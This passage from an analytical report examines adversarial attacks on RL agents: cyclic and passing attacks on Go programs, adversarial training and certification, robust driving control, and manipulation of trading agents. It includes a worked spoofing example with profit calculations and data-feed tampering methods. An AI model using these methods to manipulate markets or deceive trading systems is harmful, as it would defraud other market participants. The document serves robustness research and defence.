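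The first attack exploited how computer Go programs count the score. The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones through areas that KataGo otherwise controlled. Human players would normally agree that those stones were lost and remove them. Under the rules KataGo was trained and set up to use, the stones stay on the board, and an empty area that touches both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passed without capturing the stones, and the adversary then passed to end the game and won.

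The passing trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo's network predicted a win by an average of 134.5 points after its last move, when it was one move away from losing by 86. But the trick stopped working once KataGo used at least 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues also blocked it completely by adding a rule that stops KataGo from passing while the result could still change.

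They then trained a new adversary against KataGo with this rule in place, and it found a different weakness. The new adversary first builds a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds the group with a chain of stones that forms a closed loop. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary surrounds the loop from outside and captures it, which decides the game. KataGo could escape with simple moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

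This *cyclic attack* also works against the original KataGo, without the extra rule. The adversary used 600 visits per move in all the games below.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The 36 wins in 50 games are consistent with a true win rate anywhere from about 58% to 83%. Even so, a program with this much search plays far better than any human, and each move takes over an hour on high-end home hardware. The researchers also took five positions where KataGo had its last chance to win, from games it had lost with a million visits per move. Given a billion visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

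More search does help, though. In another ten positions, KataGo had blundered with 1,600 visits but found a winning move in eight of them with 500,000. The adversary partly made up for this by setting longer traps. When KataGo used 10 million visits, its last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when it searched less.

The two attacks needed very different amounts of computing. The passing adversary took about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The cyclic adversary took 2,223 days, or 14%. Games in which KataGo searched heavily took up much of that time, and an earlier version trained with only 7.6% of KataGo's computing won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 visits.

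### From one program to others

Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary only against KataGo, then tested it without further training against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs. The low rates are unsurprising because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves, and the predictions were often wrong.

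One of the researchers, an expert Go player, did much better after studying records of the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on KGS, a public Go server. The program was a version of KataGo run by someone unconnected with the research. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that a human professional would almost never lose against anyone. Other players have since used the attack to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

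The weakness does not depend on one program's weights or on an exact sequence of moves. The human players had far less access than the trained adversary, yet they won far more often than it did against programs it hadn't trained on. They could adapt the general idea to each opponent. But they might not have found that idea without the adversary's games to learn from.

### Why ratings miss this kind of weakness

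A game is *transitive* if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. Rock-paper-scissors is not transitive, and neither is Go when the cyclic adversary is one of the players. KataGo beats professionals and the adversary beats KataGo, but novices beat the adversary. When Wang and colleagues let the public play the adversary on KGS, it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

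This comparison slightly favours the humans, because the adversary predicted their moves as if they played like KataGo. The researchers doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have changed the result much. The adversary's openings are poor by any normal standard, and people easily notice its traps.

A weak player can also avoid a trap by accident. An early, much weaker version of KataGo lost fewer games to some later versions of the adversary than the strongest KataGo did. An expert who examined the games thought this was because the early version often made unnecessary defensive moves. A stronger player uses those turns to gain points elsewhere, but some of the moves happened to save the group that the adversary was trying to capture.

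Go players usually compare strength with ratings such as Elo, which give each player one number and predict results from the difference. These ratings cannot represent three players where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. A highly rated player may therefore have a simple weakness that even a low-rated opponent can exploit.

The same problem affects developers who judge each new version of an agent by whether it beats the last one. Wang and colleagues' results are evidence against an earlier argument they cite, that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, at least when one player has trained specifically to beat another. Greater transitivity would make comparisons between versions reliable among the strongest players.

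### The same approach against AlphaZero

At DeepMind, Timbers and colleagues trained an adversary against their own copy of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games through self-play. The adversary searched ahead, using AlphaZero's network to predict AlphaZero's moves. In Go, it found a way to win however much AlphaZero searched, although this took much longer when AlphaZero searched more.

Their 2020 attack resembled the passing trick. The adversary kept playing until the board was almost full, and AlphaZero then passed in a position that counted as a loss, although its network predicted a certain win. Enough search sometimes showed that passing was bad, in one case lowering AlphaZero's estimated chance of winning from 100% to 23%. It still passed, because the search had already visited that move so many times.

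Wang and colleagues report that in later work from 2022, the DeepMind adversary won 90% of games against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The significance of these win rates depends on AlphaZero's strength, which is hard to establish because the program is private and never played KataGo or a ranked human. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays somewhere between the level of the world's top 300 players and slightly above the best. Their own attack beat a clearly superhuman program, but the two results together are better evidence of a general problem than either alone, because the two groups attacked separately trained programs.

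In chess, by contrast, Timbers and colleagues could exploit a version of AlphaZero trained on 50,000 batches of data, but not one trained on 100,000 or more. They believe the adversary never found a first win and so had nothing to learn from. The victim wasn't especially strong. With search, it beat the chess program Stockfish at level 5 but no higher, so the failed attack is weak evidence about whether the best chess programs have similar weaknesses. One way to help an adversary find a first win is to train it gradually, starting against weak versions of the victim, as Wang and colleagues did.

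### Why self-play leaves gaps

An agent that trains against itself can still have weaknesses, even though it always faces an opponent trying to beat it. Some idealized forms of self-play provably reach a Nash equilibrium, where no weaknesses remain. Researchers have offered several explanations for why actual self-play falls short of this.

One explanation is that, during training, the agent rarely meets the positions used in these attacks. A strong Go player has no reason to let an opponent surround a huge loop of stones, so games between two copies of KataGo seldom contain one. Wang and colleagues suspect that the passing trick works for a similar reason. Timbers and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero met boards like the ones in their attack only at the very start of training, and then forgot how to score them. The passing adversary's own network supports this view, because it accurately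 predicted the results of its games. A neural network can therefore learn to judge these positions if it is trained on enough of them.

Unfamiliarity cannot fully explain why the victims lost. Gleave and colleagues found that opponents moving at random caused almost as much unusual activity in the victims' networks as the adversaries did. Yet the random opponents almost always lost, except in the penalty shootout. An agent may handle most unfamiliar situations well enough but fail in a few, and training an adversary is a good way to find those few.

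Another explanation is that self-play can cycle through the same strategies. Suppose an agent plays mostly rock. Its copy learns to play paper, the agent answers with scissors, and the copy returns to rock. Each new policy beats the one before, but neither player gets closer to the equilibrium. Training can also settle at a point where no small change helps either copy, although a very different opponent would beat them. Gleave and colleagues think their method finds such opponents because each adversary starts from random weights, far from anything the victim trained against.

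If this were the main cause, each program should have its own weaknesses, depending on how its training went. The passing adversary fits this prediction, because it became so specialized as it trained that its win rate against an older version of KataGo fell to about 22%. But the idea behind the cyclic attack beat several programs that different teams had trained, which fits the prediction poorly.

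That points to a shared cause, such as how the programs' networks process the board. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that Go programs have difficulty evaluating a group that loops back on itself. Networks like KataGo's combine information from small neighbouring patches of the board, and no single patch shows whether a chain closes into a loop. Wang and colleagues compared pairs of positions that differed by one stone, which completed or broke the loop. KataGo's internal activity was similar for both until layer 26 of the network, where a few components responded very differently. This suggests that the mistake arises around that layer, but the comparison doesn't explain why.

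Rare positions and unsuitable networks could also combine to cause the weakness. If loops are hard for a network to evaluate and almost never occur in self-play, its mistakes about them hardly affect its results, so training does little to correct them. Further training on looped positions made KataGo resist the original cyclic adversary but not a retrained one, which fits either explanation.

### Equal strength, unequal exploitability

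If ordinary results are a poor measure of exploitability, two agents that do equally well against each other could differ greatly against a trained adversary. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic* (Rubin, 2026) reports this in a card game designed for AI competitions. The champion program, ByteRL, chooses its actions directly from a neural network. Rubin built an agent that searches instead. Before each turn, it samples hidden cards the opponent might have, tries plans against them and picks the plan with the best average result.

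One version of this agent won 50.5% of its games against ByteRL, so the two were about equal. Rubin then froze each program and trained a separate exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter trained against ByteRL won 90.1% of its games. Exploiters won 61.9% against a search agent that sampled 16 versions of the hidden cards and 69.3% against one that sampled 64.

The comparison isn't exact. Rubin let the search agents know the opponent's deck when measuring exploitability but not when measuring strength, and the 50.5% comes from an agent that sampled 64 versions rather than 16. All the tests covered only play after deck selection. A trained exploiter gives only a lower bound on exploitability, so search may have made the agents harder to learn against without removing their flaws. Still, a gap of more than 20 points is large for agents so closely matched, and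 it agrees with the finding that KataGo became harder to beat when it searched more.

### Whether a real attacker could practise enough

The trained adversaries had advantages that a real attacker might lack. They could play a frozen victim as often as they liked, and in Go they could run its network on any position. The cyclic adversary trained on about a million games. A trader who tried one attack per minute on a US stock exchange would need about ten years to match that, and would lose money on every failed attempt. The victim's owner would probably notice the attacks or retrain the agent long before then.

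An attacker who has bought or downloaded a copy of the victim can practise against it privately. Computing power may not be a serious obstacle, since the robot adversaries each took only 8 hours to train on a few processor cores. A similar attack on a car's driving policy would also need a simulator that reproduces how the car responds in traffic.

Once somebody has found a weakness in an agent, others may be able to exploit it without having a copy of the agent. The people who beat Go programs with the cyclic attack had no access to the programs' networks and had not played them thousands of times. Wang and colleagues conclude that an attacker could develop an attack on a public system and then use it against a private one. This is the best answer to the objection that attackers need a copy of their target, because using an attack can require less access and effort than discovering it.

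Outside Go, an attack that beats one agent may work less well against others. The Go programs all learned the same game under similar rules, mostly by similar methods. Trading firms use different data, holdings and goals, so a flaw in one firm's agent may not exist in another's. Failed attempts also cost more in a market than on a Go server. If an attack succeeded only 6% of the time, as the cyclic adversary did against Leela Zero, each success would have to earn more than 15 times what a failure cost to break even. People could also copy the cyclic attack because they understood it, but it is less obvious what they could copy from a robot lying contorted on the ground.

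Timbers and colleagues suggest that their method might help someone exploit an algorithmic trader, but they did not test this. They also point out that developers could use it to find weaknesses before anyone else does, and fix them. Developers can search for weaknesses more easily than most attackers because they already have the agent, its simulator and permission to run it as often as they like.

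## Training an agent to withstand attack

*Adversarial training* makes attacks part of an agent's training. A developer trains an adversary against the agent, then trains the agent on games or situations in which that adversary beat it. The developer can repeat these two steps as long as the computing budget allows. This gives the agent practice in situations that ordinary self-play leaves out.

### Three standards of success

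The easiest standard to meet is that the agent no longer loses to the adversary that used to beat it. Meeting it is weak evidence that the agent can withstand an attacker who retrains. A stricter test is to freeze the defended agent and train a new adversary against it. Most agents will probably lose to some adversary eventually, so it also matters how much training the new adversary needs to win.

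In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) formally define a victim's robustness at level p as the least computing needed to train an adversary that beats it in at least a share 1 − p of games. The victim searches a fixed amount on each move, and the adversary can't search more than that. At the 50% level, robustness can't exceed the computing needed to train the victim, because an attacker could train an equally good program the same way and win half the games. An attacker who has the victim's weights needs no training, since a copy of the victim would also win half the games.

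Experiments can only put a ceiling on this figure, because an attack that fails may simply have been a poor one.

Tseng and colleagues also compare the agent with a person of ordinary skill. The agent fails if that person, put in charge at the critical moment, would reliably have done better.

### Practising a known trap

Since December 2022, David Wu has trained KataGo against the cyclic attack, in which an adversary captures a looped chain of stones. At first, he started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions based on the attack. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other versions of it.

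The training worked well against the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attackers' website, reports that a KataGo network from May 2023 beat that adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games without using search. The adversary's win rate against a later network was 0%.

Tseng and colleagues then trained the old adversary further against the defended networks. They report in their introduction that this brought its win rate from 0% back up to 92%, with 8% of the computing used for the defence, but they don't give a search level for the 92%. Their detailed results, which cover only cyclic attacks, include search levels. The last column gives the total computing used to train each adversary, including the earlier adversaries it started from.

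| KataGo network | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's computing, as a share of KataGo's |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

The first share is 10%, not the 14% that Wang and colleagues calculated, because Tseng and colleagues use a higher estimate of the compute needed to train KataGo. The 2023 and 2024 networks that Tseng and colleagues attacked need only about 64 visits to play better than any human.

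Each new batch of training positions countered the attack that produced it. In February 2024, David Wu added positions from the adversary that had won 65% of games, and that adversary won only 3% against the May 2024 network. The researchers then trained another adversary, which won 75% of games by building a larger, oblong loop.

Another attack, called the gift attack, steers the game into a position where KataGo needlessly gives up two stones. KataGo then needs to capture a stone in return, but that would repeat an earlier board position, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the repetition rule. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, with 6% of KataGo's computing, although its win rate dropped sharply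 above 1,024 visits.

KataGo's developers began releasing larger networks in May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack these because they would have had to adapt their software first, so their results do not show whether newer versions of KataGo withstand attacks better.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Developers can add positions by hand only after somebody discovers each new attack. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated both the search for attacks and the training against them, starting with the undefended 2022 network as the victim and the original cyclic adversary. In each round, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. When the victim stopped improving, they froze it and trained the adversary until it won most games or reached its computing limit.

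Over nine rounds, training the victims took 282 GPU-days (days on one V100 graphics processor) and training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. With 256 visits per move, each victim quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it was training on. It usually beat the earlier adversaries too.

But after training against nine versions of the attack, the final victim lost 59% of games to the next version, the ninth round's adversary, at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. That adversary had used 26% as much computing as the victim. Tseng and colleagues also trained two adversaries that had never played the intermediate victims. These used 5% and 9% as much computing as the final victim and won 81% and 91% of games against it at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096.

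The adversaries in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did poorly against their victims once the victims searched even a little. The last adversary beat all of those victims, so the earlier adversaries had probably got stuck on weak strategies. A developer who had stopped before training the last adversary might have thought the problem was solved.

All the adversaries in these rounds used loops, which differed in size, position and the shape of the small group inside. These differences hardly matter to a person, who can defend against every loop by capturing the inner group in time. The networks didn't generalize this way, so they failed to meet the human standard.

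*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a similar contest over driving software. AI coding agents wrote both the attacks and the defences for Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware had to drive 60 metres of clear road in a simulator. After eight rounds, some defences had adapted and some attacks still worked. The driving experiment was a single run, with one test drive per attacker in each round, so it can't show how often either side would win.

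### Replacing the network

KataGo may misjudge loops because its network is *convolutional*, meaning it works from small patches of the board. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of the board directly, so a Go program built on one might not have this weakness.

Tseng and colleagues trained such a program from scratch by self-play, using 563 GPU-days. It won two of three games against professionals. The original cyclic adversary, which had never played it, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, a search level at which the researchers estimate the program is superhuman.

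The program also misjudged a loop on a board of only 11 by 11 lines. Black was winning, but with 512 visits the program gave White an average 79.9% chance of winning. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the loop, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

These results are good evidence that convolution is not the cause, although a much deeper transformer might still behave differently. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. However, the extra training for the attack took 409 GPU-days, 73% of the compute used to train the victim. Including the original adversary's training, the attack took more than four times the victim's compute.

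### How much more the attacks cost

*Beyond the Board*, a summary by the same research group, reports that the new attacks took more computing than attacks on an undefended KataGo. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days. The one that won 75% against the May 2024 network took 3,671 in total, and the one that won 59% after nine rounds took 7,337. The defences therefore made a cyclic attack take roughly 1.7 to 3.3 times as much computing and win less often.

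These totals assume that each attacker starts from nothing. The adversary that beat the May 2024 network started from one trained a year earlier and needed only 293 more GPU-days, or 0.7% of what it took to train that network. Once somebody publishes a working attack, the next attacker only has to update it. Attacks can also work against other victims. The last adversary from the nine rounds won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 KataGo, which it had never trained against.

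The defences gave less protection to victims that searched little. After about 500 GPU-days of training, one of the two new adversaries was winning more than 60% of games against the final victim at 256 visits. The original adversary had taken longer to learn to beat the undefended network. The new adversary's progress then stalled at higher search levels. This may be a real limit, but the original adversary also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked.

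Training on random disturbances avoids the search for attacks, which is the most computationally demanding part of this kind of training. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this approach in simple self-play games where an adversary learns which of the victim's actions to take away. Victims trained with actions missing at random averaged −1.82 against this adversary, compared with −2.45 without that training. A second version, which kept sets of randomly chosen actions blocked, did not help (−2.64).

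### Penalizing changes of action

Observation attacks allow a more direct defence. Zhang and colleagues proved that the victim's loss is limited if false observations barely change how it acts, so a developer can train for that. The training objective becomes

J(π) − κ · E[ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL(π(· | s), π(· | ŝ)) ],

where J(π) is the usual expected reward, B(s) contains the false observations permitted in state s, E averages over states, and κ sets the weight of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

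KL = Σₐ π(a | s) · ln[π(a | s) / π(a | ŝ)].

Suppose a driving agent brakes with probability 0.9 when it sees the true state. If a false observation lowers this to 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If the probability falls only to 0.88, the divergence is about 0.002. The penalty therefore discourages large changes much more strongly than small ones.

The developer has to choose κ carefully, because a car that takes the same action whatever it sees incurs no penalty but also fails to brake for pedestrians.

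### What a certificate guarantees

Training with a penalty makes large changes in action less likely but doesn't rule them out. A *certificate* is a proof that no disturbance up to a stated size can change a particular decision. *Interval bound propagation* can provide one by calculating the range of values that each part of the network could take.

Take a tiny network that decides whether to brake. Its inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1, are how near the vehicle ahead is (x₁ = 0.6) and how fast the gap is closing (x₂ = 0.3). It calculates two intermediate values and then a score:

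h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) = 0.4

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) = 0.3

g = 2h₁ − h₂ = 0.5

The car brakes when g is positive. If an attacker can shift each input by up to 0.05, x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.25 and 0.35. Then h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ is at most 0.4, so g is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2. The car will therefore brake under any attack within that limit. A search for attacks could not prove this, because it can only try some of the allowed inputs.

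If the limit is 0.1, the same calculation gives g ≥ 2 × 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, which doesn't prove that the car will brake. It would still brake, because the true minimum of g is 0.1. The calculated bound is too low because it combines the lowest h₁, which requires a low x₁, with the highest h₂, which requires a high x₁. The gap between the bound and the true minimum can grow as the ranges pass through more layers, so a method like this can fail to certify a large network that is safe.

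The certificate covers one network's decision on one observation, with each input off by at most 0.05, so the next observation needs its own certificate. It does not cover larger errors or show that braking is the right decision.

The certificate also does not cover the behavior of other drivers. If someone cuts in so that x₁ really is 0.9, the sensors correctly report 0.9, and the network has to act in a situation outside the certificate. In the cyclic attack, KataGo likewise receives the correct board position, so even a perfect certificate against false observations would not have prevented any of its losses.

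*Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, describes how defences for machine-learning models have tended to counter particular attacks. An attacker therefore needs only one method that the defence does not cover. For example, after adversarial training stopped attacks that calculate a single change to the input, researchers developed attacks that refine the change over several steps.

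### Whether robustness costs performance

Li and colleagues' experiments with four simulated robots show how much performance is lost with different kinds of robust training. "Worst-case training" in the table means training the robot directly against the strongest adversary available. SA-PPO uses a KL penalty like the one above. BARPO is Li and colleagues' own method. Each cell gives the average score without an attack, then the score under the most damaging of six attacks.

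| Robot | Conventional | Worst-case training | SA-PPO | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Worst-case training made the robots much harder to attack but far less capable. Ant lost only 61 points under attack because its score was already very low without one.

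Li and colleagues argue that training against a strong adversary can get stuck at a mediocre policy because it improves the policy in small steps and stops when no small step helps. The adversary sharply lowers the scores of fragile policies, including those that lie between a mediocre robust policy and a good one, so every small step away from the mediocre policy looks worse. In a toy problem with two states and two actions, training ended at a poor solution in this way from about a third of starting policies.

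BARPO uses a weaker adversary, which chooses the false observation that most changes the robot's action probabilities rather than the one that most reduces its reward. It also mixes in ordinary training. BARPO did better than worst-case training on every measure in the table, which supports the explanation. The theory mentioned earlier, that one policy can be best both with and without an adversary, also supports it.

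SA-PPO's results also suggest that making an agent robust doesn't always reduce its normal performance. Without an attack, it scored higher than conventional training on two robots and almost the same on Ant. RADIAL, which penalizes the policy using bounds like those in the previous section, did worse. It roughly halved Walker2d's normal score to 2,531, and the score still fell to 426 under attack.

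In Go, defensive training slightly weakened ordinary play. After nine rounds, the defended KataGo was about 107 Elo points weaker than the undefended network in ordinary play at 4,096 visits and lost 66% of games to it, though it remained far stronger than any human. Tseng and colleagues see no fundamental conflict in Go between resisting attacks and playing well, since a player who beats every opponent also beats ordinary ones. The network may have used capacity or training time on loops that would otherwise have gone to normal positions.

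### A driver trained against an adversary that plans

*Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) applied adversarial training to a simulated car turning left across oncoming traffic. The policy controls only the car's acceleration. It observes the car's speed and heading, and the position and speed of the six nearest vehicles.

Fan and colleagues criticize earlier adversaries that try to reduce the driver's total reward, since these may only make the driving slow or uncomfortable. They also criticize adversaries that choose the most harmful disturbance at each moment without planning ahead. Their adversary receives a reward only when the car crashes, and it learns to plan over many steps. At each step, it picks a target acceleration for the car, then uses the policy's gradient to find small changes to the observations that push the car towards it. The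 attack requires white-box access to the policy and control of the car's sensor data.

The driver trains against this adversary under two constraints. When its observations are accurate, its actions must have a low risk of a crash by the adversary's estimates. Its actions under false observations must stay close to those it would take under accurate ones. Training adds a penalty for breaking each constraint and increases that penalty while the violations continue.

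The table shows how often the car completed the turn without a collision. SAC is a conventional training method, and DARRL is the strongest earlier defence that Fan and colleagues tested.

| Largest change to each input | SAC | DARRL | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 96.0% |
| 0.03 | 35.4% | 57.3% | 74.5% |
| 0.05 | 6.5% | 68.2% | 87.2% |

Fan and colleagues claim an improvement of "at least 27.9%" over earlier methods. This is a relative gain; the increase from 68.2% to 87.2% is 19 percentage points. The claim doesn't hold for the smallest attack, where both older methods did slightly better. Under the largest attack, the new driver still crashed in about 13% of turns.

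Both defended drivers did better when the adversary could make larger changes, which is odd because an adversary allowed to change inputs by 0.05 could also change them by only 0.03. If each driver was the same in both tests, the adversary with the larger limit missed attacks it could have made, and the 87.2% overstates how well the new driver would do in the worst case.

Fan and colleagues chose every attack in their study. They don't say whether they trained a new adversary against the finished driving agent, the test that KataGo's defences failed. They also tried random noise and a simpler gradient attack, but measured only how much these changed the car's acceleration, not whether it crashed. The study shows that the training helps against the kind of attack it was designed for. An independent team would need to attack the finished agent to find out whether the training helps against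 other kinds.

### Whether the Go results carry over

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be an easy game in which to defend an agent. KataGo is already far better than any human, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and the rules never change. They expect defence to be harder in more open-ended settings.

Results on small boards give this argument some support. Against victims using 512 visits, none of the trained adversaries' characteristic attacks won on boards smaller than 11 by 11, perhaps because a small board has fewer positions that a program could evaluate wrongly. However, the adversaries played more than half of their training games on full-size boards, so they trained less on small ones. A driving agent's inputs include continuous speeds and distances, so its developers can train it on only a tiny share of the situations it could face.

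The lack of an exact simulator makes both attack and defense harder in trading and driving. A Go attack that works in training also works in a real game because the rules are identical, but an attack on a simulated trader or driver may depend on a mistake in the simulator. Training against that attack may then teach the real agent nothing useful. A similar problem arose even in Go. While training the gift adversary, Tseng and colleagues noticed that it was prolonging many games to the move limit, where the software scored them early. At one point 59% of games ended this way, and the researchers had to add a penalty to stop it.

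An attacker outside the company has the same difficulty, and may also face a victim that keeps changing. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update the victim while an attacker is still practising. Their adversaries kept beating frozen victims easily, but an outsider would probably have a harder time against a trading or driving agent for these reasons.

The failure to generalize from one attack to the next is more likely to carry over to driving, because it concerns how neural networks learn from examples. After the nine rounds, the victim had practised against nine kinds of loop but still lost to a tenth that a person would have treated the same way. A driving agent trained on staged cut-ins could fail at one with slightly different timing. Fan and colleagues' results don't show whether this happens, because their adversary altered what the car observed, not how other drivers behaved.

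## Manipulating trading agents through the market

A stock exchange publishes most of the orders it receives to anyone who subscribes to its data, so a trader can try to mislead a rival's agent just by placing orders. But each order is a real offer that the trader may have to honour.

### Where firms use reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning suits tasks in which each decision affects the next, including several at trading firms. *Order execution* means buying or selling a large amount in small pieces to minimize how much the firm's own trading moves the price against it. A *market maker* continually offers both to buy and to sell, and earns the small difference between the two prices. *Hedging* means trading one asset to offset the risk of another. For example, a bank that has sold options on a share keeps adjusting how much of the share it owns.

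The public evidence that firms use reinforcement learning in trading is strongest for execution. In 2020, Royal Bank of Canada launched Aiden, an execution system that the bank has said uses deep reinforcement learning. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (Ataiefard and Hemmati, 2023) cites a *Financial Times* report on a JPMorgan program that executes trades. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) calls the use of reinforcement learning for execution and trading widespread in industry, but the works it cites for this are research papers. Researchers at banks have also published reinforcement-learning methods for hedging, but this doesn't show that trading desks use them.

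Firms have a commercial reason to keep quiet about their algorithms, since a rival who knows how one works may be able to trade against it. There is no reliable public count of orders placed by trained policies.

Many trading programs also use machine learning for only part of the job. *Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) reports that most methods for choosing trades are still rule-based, even where a neural network supplies the price forecast. An attacker can fool the forecast in such a system, but how much harm this does depends on the hand-written rules.

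### Orders as inputs

Suppose the highest offer to buy a share (the best bid) is $10.00 and the lowest offer to sell (the best ask) is $10.02. Nobody trades until someone accepts one of these prices. The order book also lists less attractive offers, such as bids for 300 shares at $9.99 and 800 at $9.98.

A trading program can gain by reading the order book, the list of offers waiting to be filled, because those offers can help predict the price. If traders want to buy far more shares than others are offering to sell, the price may well rise. The agents that Ataiefard and Hemmati attacked received the ten best prices on each side of the book and the number of shares at each price.

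A simple agent might summarize the book in a single number, the imbalance:

imbalance = (bids − asks) / (bids + asks),

where "bids" and "asks" are the numbers of shares on each side. Suppose the agent buys 500 shares whenever the imbalance exceeds 0.5. With 500 shares on each side, the imbalance is 0 and the agent waits. An attacker who owns 500 shares now bids for 1,500 more, although they don't want them. The imbalance becomes (2,000 − 500) / (2,000 + 500) = 0.6. The agent buys the attacker's shares for 4 cents more than they would otherwise have fetched, and the attacker cancels the bid with a gain of $20.

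Since 2010, US law has expressly banned *spoofing*, which it defines as bidding or offering with the intent to cancel before the order is filled. The definition has to include intent because honest traders often cancel orders too, for example when news makes an old price too generous.

Until the attacker cancels, anyone can accept the false bid. If someone does, the attacker owns 1,500 unwanted shares. Suppose they can resell these only at a loss of 3 cents each, and end up $45 worse off overall. If q is the chance that this happens, the attacker's average profit is

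20(1 − q) − 45q = 20 − 65q,

which is positive only while q is below 20/65, or about 31%. If the agent takes the bait only half the time, the average gain from an unfilled bid drops to $10, and the attack pays only while q is below about 18%.

The attacker can make a fill less likely by bidding at a lower price, since sellers take the best bid first, but the agent may give less weight to orders further from the best price. If it counts the false bid at half its size, the imbalance is only about 0.43 and the agent doesn't buy. The attacker would have to bid for more than 2,000 shares to push the imbalance past the threshold of 0.5.

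The attack requires a much larger false bid in a busy market. With 50,000 shares on each side, a false bid for 1,500 shares moves the imbalance to about 0.015. Reaching 0.6 would take a bid for 150,000 shares, worth about $1.5 million at $10 each, and the agent would still buy only 500 shares.

### Attacks that edit the data feed

In many published attacks on trading programs, the attacker avoids these costs by editing the data the program receives. Faghan, Piazza and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Algorithmic Trading Policies*, attacked two agents trained with the DQN algorithm. The attacker had white-box access and could replace the latest prices in the data feed.

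Their simpler agent traded on minute-by-minute Russian share prices from 2015 and 2016 and could own at most one share. At one step, the latest minute's lowest and closing prices were both 0.35% below its opening price. The agent chose a different action when the researchers changed these figures to 0.45% for the low and 0.25% for the close. They attacked at every opportunity with a version of the fast gradient sign method and changed the agent's action in about 66% of 31,779 attempts.

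The second agent was harder to attack successfully. It used TensorTrade, an open-source framework that Faghan and colleagues say people use for real trading, and started with $10,000 and 10 bitcoin. It could choose among 181 actions, which combined buying or selling with different amounts and exit rules. The same kind of attack succeeded in only 6 of 242 attempts, and a slower method that searches for small changes succeeded in 6 of 246. The standard for success was stricter for this agent, because an attack had to turn a purchase into a sale or into waiting, for example, and not just change its size.

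Faghan and colleagues still found that the attacks reduced the second agent's total reward, although its net worth did not always fall too. The reward measured return relative to risk, so it might change a lot without a similar change in the owner's wealth. The test also lasted only 250 hourly steps, or about ten days, which is a short time for judging a trading strategy.

Their simplest attack delivered the latest observation one step late. It required no knowledge of the agent's weights, and the stale data looked genuine because they had been correct a minute or an hour earlier. An attacker would still need access to the connection. Faghan and colleagues cite a review in which 64% of trading applications used unencrypted channels for authentication and trading data. That review covered popular desktop, mobile and web platforms, so it is weak evidence about the private connections of a large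 trading firm.

A 2021 *IEEE Access* study of portfolio-management agents also altered the victim's inputs directly and used historical data, according to Ataiefard and Hemmati.

Nehemya and colleagues attacked three neural networks that used 25 minutes of price data to predict whether a share would rise or fall over the next five minutes. The networks were supervised models, trained on examples with known answers, and their predictions were right about two-thirds of the time.

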